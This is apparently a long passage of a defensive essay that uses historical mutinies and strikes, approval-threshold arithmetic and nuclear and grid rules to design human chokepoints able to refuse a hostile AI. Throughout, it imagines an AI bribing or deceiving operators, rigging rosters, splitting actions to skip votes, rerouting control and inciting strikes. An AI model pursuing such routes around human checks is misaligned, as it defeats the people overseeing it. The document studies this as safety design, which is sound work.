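That night delegates from about twenty workplaces formed the Inter-Enterprise Strike Committee, so that none of them would settle alone. The next day it issued a list of 21 demands, starting with the right to form independent unions. The government's negotiator, the deputy prime minister Tadeusz Pyka, refused to recognise the committee and tried to deal with workplaces individually. The committee kept growing, and by the end of the month it represented several hundred workplaces. On 21 August the government replaced Pyka with Mieczysław Jagielski, who agreed to negotiate with the committee.

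Jagielski came to the shipyard, where the strikers broadcast the talks over the loudspeakers they now controlled. Delegates from other workplaces taped the sessions and took the cassettes home. This made the talks common knowledge among thousands of people, so a negotiator could not easily tell the shipyard one thing and the tram depot another. But the strikers let groups of experts work out the detailed wording in private, and some workers distrusted them for it.

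Jagielski and Wałęsa signed an agreement on 31 August that allowed independent unions and the right to strike. Solidarity, the union that grew out of the committee, had about 9.4 million members at its height. The strikers' channel had worked in August because somebody overlooked a clinic telephone, but the government learned from that and had sixteen months to prepare. When it imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, it made such a channel useless by cutting telephones across the country, and it arrested thousands of activists in a single night. Solidarity survived underground, and the government had to negotiate with it again in 1989.

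### Spithead and the Nore, 1797

In the spring of 1797 Britain was at war with France and feared an invasion. The navy was the main defence, and its sailors had not had a general pay rise in well over a century. By 30 March the crews of 11 ships at Spithead, an anchorage near Portsmouth, had petitioned their admiral without getting an answer. When the Admiralty ordered the fleet to sea in mid-April, the crews of 16 battleships refused.

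Every ship sent delegates to a common council, and the crews swore an oath of unity. They asked for better pay and food, the removal of certain officers, and a royal pardon for everyone. They kept up naval discipline, let convoy escorts leave, and promised to sail at once if the French put to sea. Talks stalled because the sailors doubted they would be pardoned, and they insisted on an act of Parliament for the money. They won their terms on 15 May. No crew had left the mutiny by then, according to *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016).

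Three days before that victory, sailors at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, had also mutinied. They copied much of the Spithead method, with an oath, a committee on every ship and two delegates from each ship to a central council. Their demands went further than those at Spithead and included shore leave, a fairer division of prize money and the right to ask for the replacement of abusive officers. The government had just made concessions at Spithead and refused to make more.

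The Admiralty couldn't attack, since it had no other naval force in home waters that it trusted. Instead it stopped all mail except letters urging the men to submit. Parliament made unauthorised contact with the ships a crime. The Admiralty cut off food, placed guns on the shore and removed the buoys that marked the channels. It also offered a pardon to sailors whose ships returned to duty.

On 29 May the captain of the frigate *Clyde* read the pardon to his crew, who cheered and sailed away under fire. The crew of the *San Fiorenzo* soon followed. Edward Brenton, a lieutenant in the fleet, recalled that the departures led sailors "to doubt the firmness of each other". The remaining mutineers blockaded the Thames and detained more than a hundred merchant ships, which turned the public against them. The council gave up on 15 June, having won nothing. The navy court-martialled and hanged more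 than two dozen men.

Pfaff and colleagues used logbooks and crew lists to follow all 33 ships at the Nore and estimate what changed a crew's daily risk of leaving the mutiny. The average crew held for 22 days. Once someone had read the pardon aloud on a ship, the risk was 2.8 times as high. In their main model, each earlier departure also raised the risk for the remaining crews by about 17%, so ten departures made it nearly five times as high. Crews with a larger core of committed mutineers were more likely to hold, although this estimate is uncertain because there were so few ships.

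The figure of 2.8 may overstate what the pardon did by itself, because officers didn't read it to crews at random. The captains of the *Clyde* and *San Fiorenzo* were unusually popular and had never lost the freedom to move about their ships, so their men might have left early anyway. But sailors who knew of the offer clearly had a choice that other sailors didn't know they had.

The mutiny's leaders had sent men to Spithead and knew about the settlement and the pardon, but concealed both from the crews. Where word got out, they suggested that the settlement was a fraud. They also flogged or expelled prominent loyalists. They had every sailor swear an illegal oath, which was apparently a hanging offence, so each man's best hope was an amnesty for the whole mutiny. Pfaff and Hechter (2020), in *Insurgency and Solidarity*, extend this explanation to Spithead and find that solidarity depended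 on leaders who made their men dependent on the mutiny and kept control of them.

Workers guarding against a hostile AI shouldn't copy crews that stayed united only because they hadn't heard the other side's offer. Such a crew will split once it hears the offer, and an AI could send the offer to everyone in a second. When workers make their pledge, they have to assume that each of them will receive a good private offer, and preferably they will have discussed beforehand what it might contain.

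The terms of a pardon also affect whether subordinates hold together. At Spithead the pardon covered everyone and came at the end of the mutiny. At the Nore, crews that left early could be pardoned while others were still holding out, which gave each crew a reason to leave before the rest. Chokepoint workers could agree in advance to accept an amnesty only if it covers all of them.

Close ties within a crew didn't reliably keep it in the mutiny. Pfaff and colleagues found no link between how long a crew held out and how many of its men had served together before. The *Clyde* and *San Fiorenzo* had close-knit crews with very low desertion rates, but these men were more attached to their own ship and captain than to the other mutineers. Operators in a power station's control room could be just as loyal to one another and indifferent to the operators at the next station.

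The two fleets differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. Spithead held a single established fleet, while the ships at the Nore had come from several ports and lay scattered. The government also negotiated seriously at Spithead, which gave the sailors a reason to wait. At the Nore it refused to negotiate, which led the delegates to make threats that only hardened its position.

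### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia, as chancellor. Senior army commanders refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The elected government fled to Dresden and then Stuttgart, and a call for a general strike went out in the names of its Social Democratic ministers.

Kapp held the government buildings but needed other people's cooperation to govern. Senior officials in the ministries refused his orders. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to release money without an authorised signature, and nobody entitled to sign would do it for him. Workers shut down the trains and much of Berlin's gas, water and electricity. Millions struck across the country.

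Kapp had little time to divide his opponents. He threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, then withdrew the threat. Some generals and provincial officials sided with him. The Communist Party at first refused to defend a government it hated, but then joined the strike. Kapp gave up on 17 March, and the troops left Berlin the next day.

Kapp's intentions were obvious at once, because troops had marched through the capital and driven out the government in public view. Officials already had a rule to follow, which was to obey the constitutional government, and they could tell that Kapp's was not it. Millions of others then learned from the appeal which response to expect from each other. An agreed trigger has to supply this when an event is less obvious than a coup. The bank officials could also defend their position easily, by saying that they were following the ordinary procedure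 for paying out money and that Kapp was asking them to break it.

Historians disagree about how much the strike contributed to Kapp's defeat compared with the officials' refusal and the army's wavering support for him. The combination probably mattered, because Kapp would still have had no trains if only the officials had given in, and no money if only the power workers had.

An AI would need some of these groups much less than Kapp did. It could draft decrees and keep accounts without a ministry. Withholding the bank's signature would stop the AI only while other banks and officials refused unsigned payments.

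The refusal was hard to stop. The strikers had agreed on getting rid of Kapp but not on what would come next. In the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, workers had taken up arms against the coup, and many wanted much more than the old government's return. The restored government sent in the army and right-wing volunteer units, and more than 1,000 of the rebels died.

### The British miners, 1984-85

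British miners had more practice at striking together than almost anyone. A coal strike helped bring down a Conservative government in 1974. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government withdrew a plan to close pits when miners threatened to strike, partly because coal stocks were too low.

In 1977 Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative member of Parliament, wrote a plan for defeating a strike in a state-owned industry. It recommended building up coal at the power stations, arranging imports, fitting stations to burn oil as well as coal, and hiring non-union lorry drivers. After 1981 the Conservative government let the coal stocks grow.

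In March 1984 the National Coal Board, which ran the state's mines, announced a new round of closures. Miners in Yorkshire and Scotland stopped work, and the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) spread the strike area by area instead of holding a national ballot. Nottinghamshire's miners held their own vote and rejected the strike, by about two to one at Bevercotes colliery. The county's pits were productive, and a regional bonus scheme from the late 1970s paid many of its miners well, so they had more to lose by striking and less reason to fear closure. Only around 2,000 of the county's 32,000 miners stayed on strike. The others said they had been given no national vote, and they resented the pickets who came from Yorkshire to stop them working.

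The split made the coal stocks last longer. Suppose a power station has enough coal for S days, and that the miners still working supply a fraction s of what it burns. The stock then lasts

T = S / (1 − s) days.

To take invented numbers, a coal stock that lasts 90 days if every miner strikes will last 150 days if a breakaway region supplies 40% of the coal, and 225 days if it supplies 60%. Burning oil or imported coal also raises s. The strikers had no wages, and the courts froze their union's funds. They had also begun the strike in spring, when demand for electricity was about to fall. The country got through the following winter without the power cuts that the miners had counted on.

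The strike's best chance came from a much smaller group, the pit deputies, who supervised safety underground. A mine could not legally operate without them, which made them a chokepoint. They had their own union, and in the autumn of 1984 more than 80% of those who voted supported a strike, which would have closed the Nottinghamshire pits as well. In October, a day before their strike was due to begin, their leaders accepted a separate settlement that promised an independent review of pit closures, but the review's findings did not bind the Coal Board.

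The Board also approached miners individually, writing to them at home and offering extra money to men who returned before Christmas. Chris Butcher, a Bevercotes miner whom newspapers called Silver Birch, toured the coalfields encouraging others to go back. By early March 1985 large numbers had returned, and the union's delegates voted to end the strike without an agreement. Many of Nottinghamshire's miners then formed a separate union.

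Che and colleagues describe a bystander who stays out of a conflict because she thinks the attacker has a particular quarrel with someone else. Nottinghamshire's miners behaved much the same way in 1984. They weren't necessarily foolish, since the strike might have failed even with their help, and they got several more years of wages. But their pits' productivity did not protect them for long. Bevercotes closed in 1993, along with many other pits in the county.

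### What larger counts add

Famous cases are a poor sample because historians seldom write about crews that complained but kept sailing. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, addressed this with a method borrowed from the study of rare diseases. They collected 62 mutinies in the Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820, leaving out the two mass mutinies of 1797. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 284 ship-years (one ship in one year) from a list of about 4,400 ships. Usable records had survived for 179 of these. They then looked for conditions that were more common on the mutinous ships.

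Sickness was the strongest predictor of mutiny. Mutinous ships had about three times the sickness rate of other ships, and the risk rose sharply once more than a tenth of a crew was ill. Short rations, accidents and the last year of a war, when sailors were waiting for their release and back pay, also made mutiny more likely. Crowding and forced recruitment made no detectable difference, although sailors hated both. Hechter and colleagues conclude that people put up with hardships they regard as normal and rebel when something unexpected shows that their superiors have failed them. A sudden incident affects everyone at once, which gives them a common moment to act.

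Flogging followed a similar pattern. At low levels, more flogging was associated with less mutiny, perhaps because sailors thought some punishment kept order. At high levels, each increase raised the risk of mutiny more than the one before. An AI could exploit this tolerance by making its instructions slightly worse each month, so that no single change shocked anyone. An agreed trigger, such as a fixed number of disabled alarms, doesn't depend on anyone being shocked.

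Ships serving with a fleet or squadron had roughly three to six times the odds of mutiny of ships sailing alone, depending on what else the model controlled for. About 65% of the mutinies happened in harbours and anchorages, where other crews were close by. Sailors evidently wanted to be near admirals who could grant their demands. A worker who can reach somebody with the power to fix a problem seems more likely to object than one who can't. Marines, who were aboard partly to guard the officers, made no detectable difference to the odds of mutiny.

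Hechter and colleagues also found in the trial records that protest letters and collective oaths appeared in more than half of the mutinies. Sailors often signed the letters in a circle so that officers couldn't tell who had signed first. Cason and Mui got a similar effect in the laboratory by shuffling the labels that identified who had resisted. Petty officers were experienced sailors who directed the others' work. They made up only 13% of the crews but about 30% of the 199 men the navy identified as leaders. The people an AI would most want as allies may therefore be the same people their colleagues would follow in a refusal.

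The mutineers won at least one of their demands in about half of the cases, but the navy hanged or severely flogged convicted men in more than two thirds, so sailors could be punished even when they got what they wanted. *The Genesis of Rebellion*, a later book from the same research, puts the number of ships with full mutinies at 64, according to ASU News' *ASU professor receives book award for social science history* (2021).

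These comparisons explain how mutinies began better than they explain how mutineers stayed united. Studies of workplaces are closer to everyday cooperation. In *The Organizational and Social Foundations of Worker Resistance*, Roscigno and Hodson (2004) used 82 ethnographies, which are detailed accounts by researchers who observed a workplace closely, to find which combinations of conditions went with different kinds of resistance. Strikes were more likely where workers had a union and serious personal conflicts with supervisors. Individual resistance, such as avoiding work or staying away, was more typical of badly organised workplaces with no history of collective action.

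An AI supervisor might never lose its temper and could approve every request for leave. If bad bosses are part of why unions strike, a dangerous AI supervisor that was pleasant to work for would face less resistance than it should. This is an extrapolation, since every supervisor in these workplaces was human.

Dixon, Roscigno and Hodson (2004), in *Unions, Solidarity, and Striking*, used a larger set of 133 ethnographies and found that neither a union nor solidarity among workers was strongly linked to strikes on its own, but strikes were more likely where both were present. The sample may be unrepresentative, because ethnographers choose which workplaces to study and may favour those where interesting things are happening.

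*Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) analysed 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Government agents had interviewed employers and workers and recorded failures as well as successes. Workers won some or all of their demands in about 53% of the strikes. The table gives the average change in the chance of success associated with each condition, after allowing for differences such as industry and year.

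| Condition, from Isaac and colleagues | Change in the chance of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A union supported the strike | about +14 |
| Fewer than 98% of the workforce joined | about −8 |
| Fewer than half of the workforce joined | about −11 |
| The employer hired replacement workers | about −33 |
| Replacement workers in New York, where police protected them | about −35 |
| Replacement workers in Chicago, where the mayor restrained the police | about −21 |

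Replacement workers hurt a strike about as much as all the measured forms of solidarity together helped it. Even when every worker in a firm joined, 42% of strikes failed. Employers may have hired replacements mainly for strikes that were already weak, which would exaggerate the effect. But employers in New York and Chicago used replacements about equally often, so the difference between the two cities suggests that outsiders can change how much replacement matters. More recently, replacements took the jobs of the striking air traffic controllers whom President Reagan dismissed in 1981.

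Replacements can also refuse to work. Isaac and colleagues describe a foundry in Newark that recruited 50 men from New York City in 1881 without telling them that its workers were on strike. When the men arrived and found out, they refused to work and demanded a day's pay for the journey. Chokepoint workers would need a way to reach their possible replacements, who may know only what the AI has told them.

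### What these cases cannot show

Counting failures along with successes reduces the bias towards famous victories but doesn't remove it. If a ruler quietly buys off the one person who might have objected, there is no strike to count. Sailors on trial also had good reason to hide what they had planned, and the navy wrote most of the records.

In most of these disputes, people were defending their own pay, food or jobs against a ruler whose demands they could see. Chokepoint workers might be paid very well and only suspect that the equipment they are installing has a harmful purpose. They might also have very little time, whereas the Gdańsk strikers had more than two weeks to build their committee and correct an early mistake.

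No past ruler could talk to every subordinate at once and tailor the message to each. In 1797 the government issued a single pardon, which officers read to whole crews. The Coal Board could write to every miner, but it couldn't talk with each one separately every evening, learn who had debts or a sick child, and adjust its offer by morning. Pyka couldn't have telephoned the tram depot in Wałęsa's voice. An AI might do all of this, so subordinates would probably need at least the methods that held earlier groups together.

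Solidarity does not guarantee good judgement either. In 1974, electricity workers in Northern Ireland helped bring down an elected government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power.

### Conditions to build in

- The ruler has no quick substitute. The American strike data support this most strongly, and Britain's coal stocks show that a reserve of supplies can do the same job as a reserve of workers.
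- Every unit settles through one body, and nobody accepts a separate deal. Spithead held on these terms and Gdańsk was saved by adopting them, while the pit deputies gave up the miners' best chance by settling alone.
- Workers control a channel of their own and hear the negotiations directly. The evidence is mainly from Gdańsk, where the management's loudspeakers nearly ended the strike and the strikers' loudspeakers later helped to hold it together.
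- The pledge survives a good offer that everyone knows about. At the Nore, the risk of a crew leaving nearly tripled once it had heard the pardon.
- A recognisable event tells people when to act. The Kapp Putsch supplied one in public, and the naval data link mutiny to sudden failures more than to familiar hardships.
- Respected workers can object without exposing whoever moved first. Petty officers led far more than their share of mutinies, and sailors signed their letters in a circle.
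- The demand is limited, and people know when they will go back to work. Spithead's sailors managed this. The evidence is thinner here, because the Nore and the Ruhr differed from Spithead in much else.

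## Choosing the posts, the number who must agree and the grounds for refusing

The designer of a human chokepoint first identifies the posts the AI cannot do without, then decides how many of their holders must approve a critical action, and then sets the grounds on which they may refuse. The order matters because an approval threshold gives no protection if the AI can get someone outside the group to do the job.

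### Listing the posts

The list covers all the work that the AI's hardware, power and supplies depend on and that only people do. For each post, it records how many people can do the work, how long it takes to train another, and how long the system would run if they all stopped. It also needs a column for stand-ins who could do the work tolerably at short notice, such as supervisors, retired staff and crews at other sites.

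The figures below are invented, for a data centre with its own gas-fired power plant.

| Post | People who can do it | Time to train another | Stand-ins | System runs without them for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage switching | 6 | 18 months | None | About 3 weeks |
| Cooling plant | 12 | 4 months | 30 people at two sister sites, a day away | 2 days |
| Fuel delivery | 40 | 2 weeks | Hundreds of other drivers | 10 days |
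| Swapping failed servers | 25 | 1 day, with an earpiece | Almost anyone | Months, with slowly falling output |

A refusal has force if the system would fail before stand-ins could take over. The six switching technicians meet this condition on their own. Without stand-ins, a refusal by the 12-person cooling crew would stop the site much sooner, but crews from the sister sites would arrive a day before it failed. The cooling crew therefore has leverage only if the 30 people in those crews also refuse, so the chokepoint is 42 people at three sites. The drivers and the server crew have almost no leverage.

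A group of six is easy to assemble but also cheap to bribe. Training four more switching technicians would make bribery more expensive and provide cover for illness. The newcomers would have to join the same pact, because otherwise they could do the work that the original six refuse to do.

The workers gain more from the list than the AI does. An AI that saw the list would know whom to approach, but an AI that schedules the work probably knows that already, whereas a technician may not know that she is one of only six.

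### Air traffic controllers who proved replaceable

Training time alone can be misleading. *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reports that before 1981 American air traffic controllers took four to five years on average to qualify fully. Their union, PATCO, expected a strike to halt air traffic almost at once. On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 people in the controller workforce walked out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's special investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired nearly all who stayed out.

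The NTSB found that the air traffic control system could still handle 75 to 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. According to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers did the work. Together they were about a third the size of the old workforce.

The airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, had drawn up detailed plans for a strike long before it began, as the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* recounts. Months of open conflict then gave the government time to position military controllers where they would be most useful and to move staff from quiet towers to busier ones, according to AINonline's *Control issues 25 years after PATCO strike* (2006). At the end of the first week, the FAA also reduced the workload by ordering the 22 largest airports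 to halve their scheduled flights for at least a month, Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported.

The government won the strike, but the effects on air traffic control lasted for years. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400 and had recovered only to 8,300 by September 1985, according to McLure. The FAA kept some special limits on traffic until December 1983. In the autumn of 1981 the NTSB judged that the FAA was not compromising basic procedures to keep the system going, but a consultant to GAO concluded in 1986 that the system no longer provided the same level of safety as before the strike. Ten years after the walkout the FAA was still about 700 controllers short of its goal, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

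The strikers were right that nobody could train replacements quickly, but this didn't help them because the government could manage without replacing them all. An AI might manage with even less. A data centre could stop serving paying customers and run only the computing the AI needs for itself. If that took a fifth of the servers, a cooling reserve that normally lasts two days might last ten. The last column of the list should therefore show how long the system can supply the AI's minimum, which may be much longer than it can run as usual.

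Replacements can also oppose the return of the people they replaced. When GAO asked the FAA's later workforce about rehiring some of the fired controllers, more than 60% opposed it. Reserves should belong to the pact from the start, before anyone offers them a job that depends on breaking it.

### How many must agree

Suppose five operators control an action that could do great harm, such as handing control of a substation to new software. The AI has a 20% chance of winning over each of them, by bribery, threats or deceit, and its success with one has no effect on its chances with the others. If the action needs k approvals, it passes with probability

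P(k) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(5−i), summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i operators out of five. With a threshold of three, for example, the AI wins over exactly three operators 5.12% of the time, exactly four 0.64% of the time and all five 0.03% of the time, which adds up to 5.8%.

Thresholds also block legitimate actions. Suppose each of five operators wrongly refuses a legitimate action 5% of the time. If three must approve, the action fails only when at least three operators wrongly refuse it, but if all five must approve, a single wrong refusal blocks it.

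The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that a single false story fools everyone. The probability of harm then becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × P(k).

| Approvals needed | Harmful action passes | Legitimate action fails | Harmful action passes if a shared false story is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | under 0.001% | 71% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.003% | 34% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
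| 5 | 0.03% | 23% | 10.03% |

Managers who lose nearly a quarter of their legitimate requests to a unanimity rule will soon look for a way around it, however safe it looks. Suppose there are a thousand legitimate requests for every harmful one, and leave the shared story aside. Requiring four approvals instead of three then makes sense if a harmful action does more than about 420 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a legitimate request. Requiring five instead of four makes sense only if it does about 32,000 times as much. Some actions at a chokepoint may be that dangerous, but most are not, so a site will probably want more than one threshold.

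Requiring more approvals cannot reduce the risk below the chance that one false story deceives every operator. If all five operators read the same screen, their five signatures add little protection beyond a single check of it. Suppose that having someone read a gauge by hand cuts the chance of a shared deception from 10% to 2%. Requiring three approvals would then let through 7.7% of harmful actions, fewer than requiring five would without the gauge.

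The AI can also beat a sound threshold by choosing who is asked. In a pool of twenty operators, with the same 20% chance of winning over each, the AI wins over at least three 79% of the time. If it also writes the roster, it can put those three on the same shift. Repeated requests also improve its chances. If each attempt had an independent 5.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 45% of the time. Attempts would rarely be independent, because the same people would remember the last request, but a refusal should still go on record so that the next shift knows about it. An absent operator should count as a refusal, or the AI could win a vote by sending people away on other tasks.

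Someone also has to decide which actions need approval at all. *Authority to Operate Equipment* (1993), the US Department of Energy's guidance for its nuclear sites, makes the operations manager responsible for deciding which minor jobs, such as pumping out certain uncontaminated sumps, can be done without informing the control room. An AI that could add to such a list, or split one large change into many minor ones, could avoid the vote entirely.

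### What missile crews add

Launching the US Air Force's Minuteman III nuclear missiles requires approval at two levels. First, two officers in an underground launch centre must turn their keys at the same moment. At one launch centre, now maintained by the National Park Service, the switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both, according to the Service's *EWO Countdown*. Turning the keys sends only one "launch vote", and a launch takes two votes from separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The second vote can also come from an airborne command centre.

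Chokepoint workers could borrow this arrangement. Suppose ten operators work as five pairs in separate control rooms, a pair approves only if both members agree, and a critical action needs approval from two pairs. With the same odds as before, the AI wins over a given pair 4% of the time, a harmful action passes 1.5% of the time, and a legitimate action fails 0.04% of the time. Both error rates are lower than with three approvals out of five, but the arrangement needs twice as many people. By the same calculation, simply requiring six approvals out of ten would lower the rates further, to about 0.6% and 0.006%. But pairs have practical advantages, because each operator can see what her partner is doing and the AI has to succeed in two different rooms.

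A launch crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but several other crews acting together can override it, so no single crew can launch or prevent a launch by itself. Codes from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command add a check on the order. Without that check, every crew could fall for the same false message.

The Air Force designed the system to overcome refusals as well as to prevent rogue launches. Its Personnel Reliability Program screens out both people who might launch without orders and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. If every crew on the ground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio. Chokepoint workers would have no leverage over an AI that had a similar way to bypass them.

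Ordinary backup arrangements can accidentally give an AI a way around a crew's refusal. Each launch centre normally controls 10 missiles, but when a fault disrupted a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, crews switched control of all 50 to a single centre, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Power grids also need backup control rooms in case of faults. Moving control from one room to another should therefore be a critical action with its own approval threshold, so that an AI cannot get past a refusal by sending the work to a more willing crew.

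### When to stop, and how far to go

An agreed trigger gives workers the shared signal that the citizens in Weingast's game need. It works best if it is an event that workers can see for themselves, without judging the AI's motives, and that seldom happens in normal work. Suitable triggers might include an instruction to disable an alarm, a shipment that doesn't match its papers, or a private offer that depends on somebody's approval.

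The response should start small, because the first worker to notice something will usually be unsure. The times and numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | Who can start it | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any one worker | The disputed action waits and everything else continues | It lapses after 30 minutes unless a worker from another crew supports it |
| Check | Two workers from different crews | The crews compare their instructions and take readings by hand | Three of five approve the action, or it goes to an outside reviewer after four hours |
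| Safe state | Three of five workers, or the shift supervisor in an emergency | The crew moves the plant to a condition chosen beforehand | The outside reviewer approves a return to normal |

Any one worker can start a pause, but it lapses unless somebody else supports it, so this is not a unanimity rule. Frequent pauses would still be a nuisance. If each of five workers has a 5% chance of pausing a legitimate action, somebody will pause 23% of them. With 40 critical actions a year, that means about nine unnecessary pauses, which a site could tolerate. With 40 a day, the crews would soon learn to ignore the pauses. An AI could also set off triggers on purpose to wear people out, so the reviewer should look for bursts of false alarms.

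The nuclear industry already uses stages similar to these. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* says that operators should bring a plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its condition or it behaves in an unpredicted way. They do not have to find out who or what is to blame. US rule text reproduced by CustomsMobile allows a milder response to some faults. If important equipment falls below its minimum performance, the licence holder must either shut down the reactor or take a remedy that the licence permits. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains that if the most serious limits are breached, the reactor must shut down and cannot restart until the NRC formally authorises it.

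A safe state for a reactor may be dangerous for a grid. If grid operators respond to a suspicious instruction by cutting off a city, they harm hospitals and households and may do what the AI wanted. Their safe state might be to keep supplying power on the last schedule that people checked and accept no new software or transfers of control. The designer has to write down each post's own safe state and how long the crew can hold it.

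A written trigger does not guarantee that anyone will notice when it is met. At the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi, faulty turbine controls made the reactor's power swing between 63% and 76%. The plant's procedures called for an immediate shutdown if the swings reached 10%. The operators didn't realise the swings had reached that limit, and an automatic system eventually shut the reactor down, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grand Gulf*. The operators were trained and licensed, they had a numerical rule, and nobody was trying to deceive them, so a crew would need regular drills before relying on a subtler trigger.

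A list of triggers also doesn't cover events that its writers did not foresee. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* points out that deciding whether to shut down a reactor is easy when inspectors find a broken component covered by the plant's technical specifications, which state how long the reactor may keep running. Other findings require judgement, and an AI that writes persuasive explanations would have its best chance of swaying the decision in those cases.

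### Existing authority to refuse

A worker who pauses a critical action will want to know whether she can lose her job for it. Some operators already have a duty to refuse certain instructions, and refusing out of duty is easier to defend than a personal decision to disobey.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the continent's grid. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a company that runs a power plant must follow instructions from the company running the transmission system, unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must report this and be able to produce the requirement it relied on. A companion standard makes the same exception for instructions from the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area.

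Two other rules in the same standard are useful models. The first gives control room operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring equipment and communication links, so an AI could not properly turn these off for "maintenance" without asking them. The second requires the transmission company to respect the stricter operating limit when two companies disagree about it. Chokepoint workers could likewise follow whichever of two conflicting instructions allows less.

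These duties have two weaknesses as protection against an AI. They belong to companies, so an operator whose employer supports the instruction cannot rely on them alone. They also allow refusal only for a specific violation, such as an order that would overload a transformer, so not knowing what an order is for is not a recognised reason to refuse it.

Licensed reactor operators have stronger authority. The crew on shift approves all work that could affect safe operation, and the shift manager controls the activities needed for safety, according to the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which the NRC uses to train its inspectors. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the plant may run below its minimum crew for at most two hours. A reactor crew therefore has great legal leverage, but they would do much better to stay at the controls and refuse the disputed action than to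 walk out.

Newer rules allow software to take over part of this authority. Some reactors adjust their output to follow demand from the grid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* permit this at plants licensed under the new rules if a licensed operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. Automatic refusal makes sense as protection against human error, and it helped at Grand Gulf, but it offers much less protection if the AI can alter the control system. By contrast, a person must approve any departure from the licence that an emergency requires, and at plants with senior operators that person must be a senior operator. A chokepoint rule could use similar wording and require a person's approval where the current rule only permits it.

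American law also protects some individuals who refuse to work. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars employers from punishing nuclear workers who refuse to take part in a practice that the Act or the Atomic Energy Act makes unlawful, if they have told the employer what is illegal about it. The Labor Management Relations Act does not count it as a strike when people stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions at their workplace. Neither law clearly covers a technician who fears that a job that is lawful and harmless where it is done will help an AI hurt people elsewhere. Legislators would need to add that protection, or employers could write it into contracts that the AI cannot amend.

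### Power workers who brought down a government

People who can stop a dangerous AI can usually stop other things too. In January 1974 a power-sharing Executive of Protestant and Catholic parties took office in Northern Ireland. Many Protestants opposed both the Executive and a planned council linking Northern Ireland with the Irish Republic. On 14 May the elected Assembly voted 44 to 28 against a motion condemning both. That evening the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) announced a general strike, according to the *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike* from CAIN, an archive of the Northern Ireland conflict.

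*Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes the UWC as a small, informal committee, with only about a dozen people at its meeting on the Saturday before the strike. Its main asset was support among the power workers, who planned to cut electricity output from about 725 megawatts to 400. Most people ignored the strike on the first morning. Then power cuts closed factories, and paramilitary groups hijacked vehicles, blocked roads and frightened people away from work. By 20 May electricity output was about a third of normal.

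The government had no adequate stand-ins for the strikers. On 18 May members of the Executive learned that the Army could not run the power stations alone. According to Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, about 40% of the staff at the Coolkeeragh station were still turning up, but the minister of commerce, John Hume, heard that the much larger Ballylumford station would shut down completely if the Coolkeeragh staff kept working. Hume (1974) told the Assembly that part of the power supply could collapse at any moment. The Army took over 21 petrol stations on 27 May, and the UWC responded that Ballylumford would close at midnight. The head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, resigned the next day, which effectively ended power-sharing.

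By then the UWC was deciding who could buy petrol and which services could operate. It had offered to keep the power stations running at 60% of output if the government closed industrial sites. Aveyard argues in *‘We couldn't do a Prague’* (2015) that accepting the offer would have undermined the Executive and given the strikers a large part in running the economy. A promise to protect essential services can therefore give more power to whoever decides which services are essential.

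The power workers did not fully control their leverage either. Anderson recounts that paramilitary leaders settled the date of the strike at the headquarters of the Ulster Defence Association, the largest of their groups. Its commander, Andy Tyrie, had told the UWC that there would be no strike until he said so. An AI that a government was about to restrict could play a similar part by finding a chokepoint crew with a grievance, encouraging them to strike and arranging for others to intimidate anyone who kept working. Making it easier for the crew to refuse would then help the AI.

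Another loyalist group, the United Unionist Action Council, tried the same strategy in May 1977 and failed. The Ballylumford power station supplied about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity, and its workers said they would join only if the strike had clear support throughout industry. They kept working despite heavy pressure, according to Lynn and Melaugh's *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. The government still could not have fully replaced them. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977), troops could have met little more than half of normal spring demand and would have needed the stations' senior managers, and the power workers had made it clear that they would not work beside troops.

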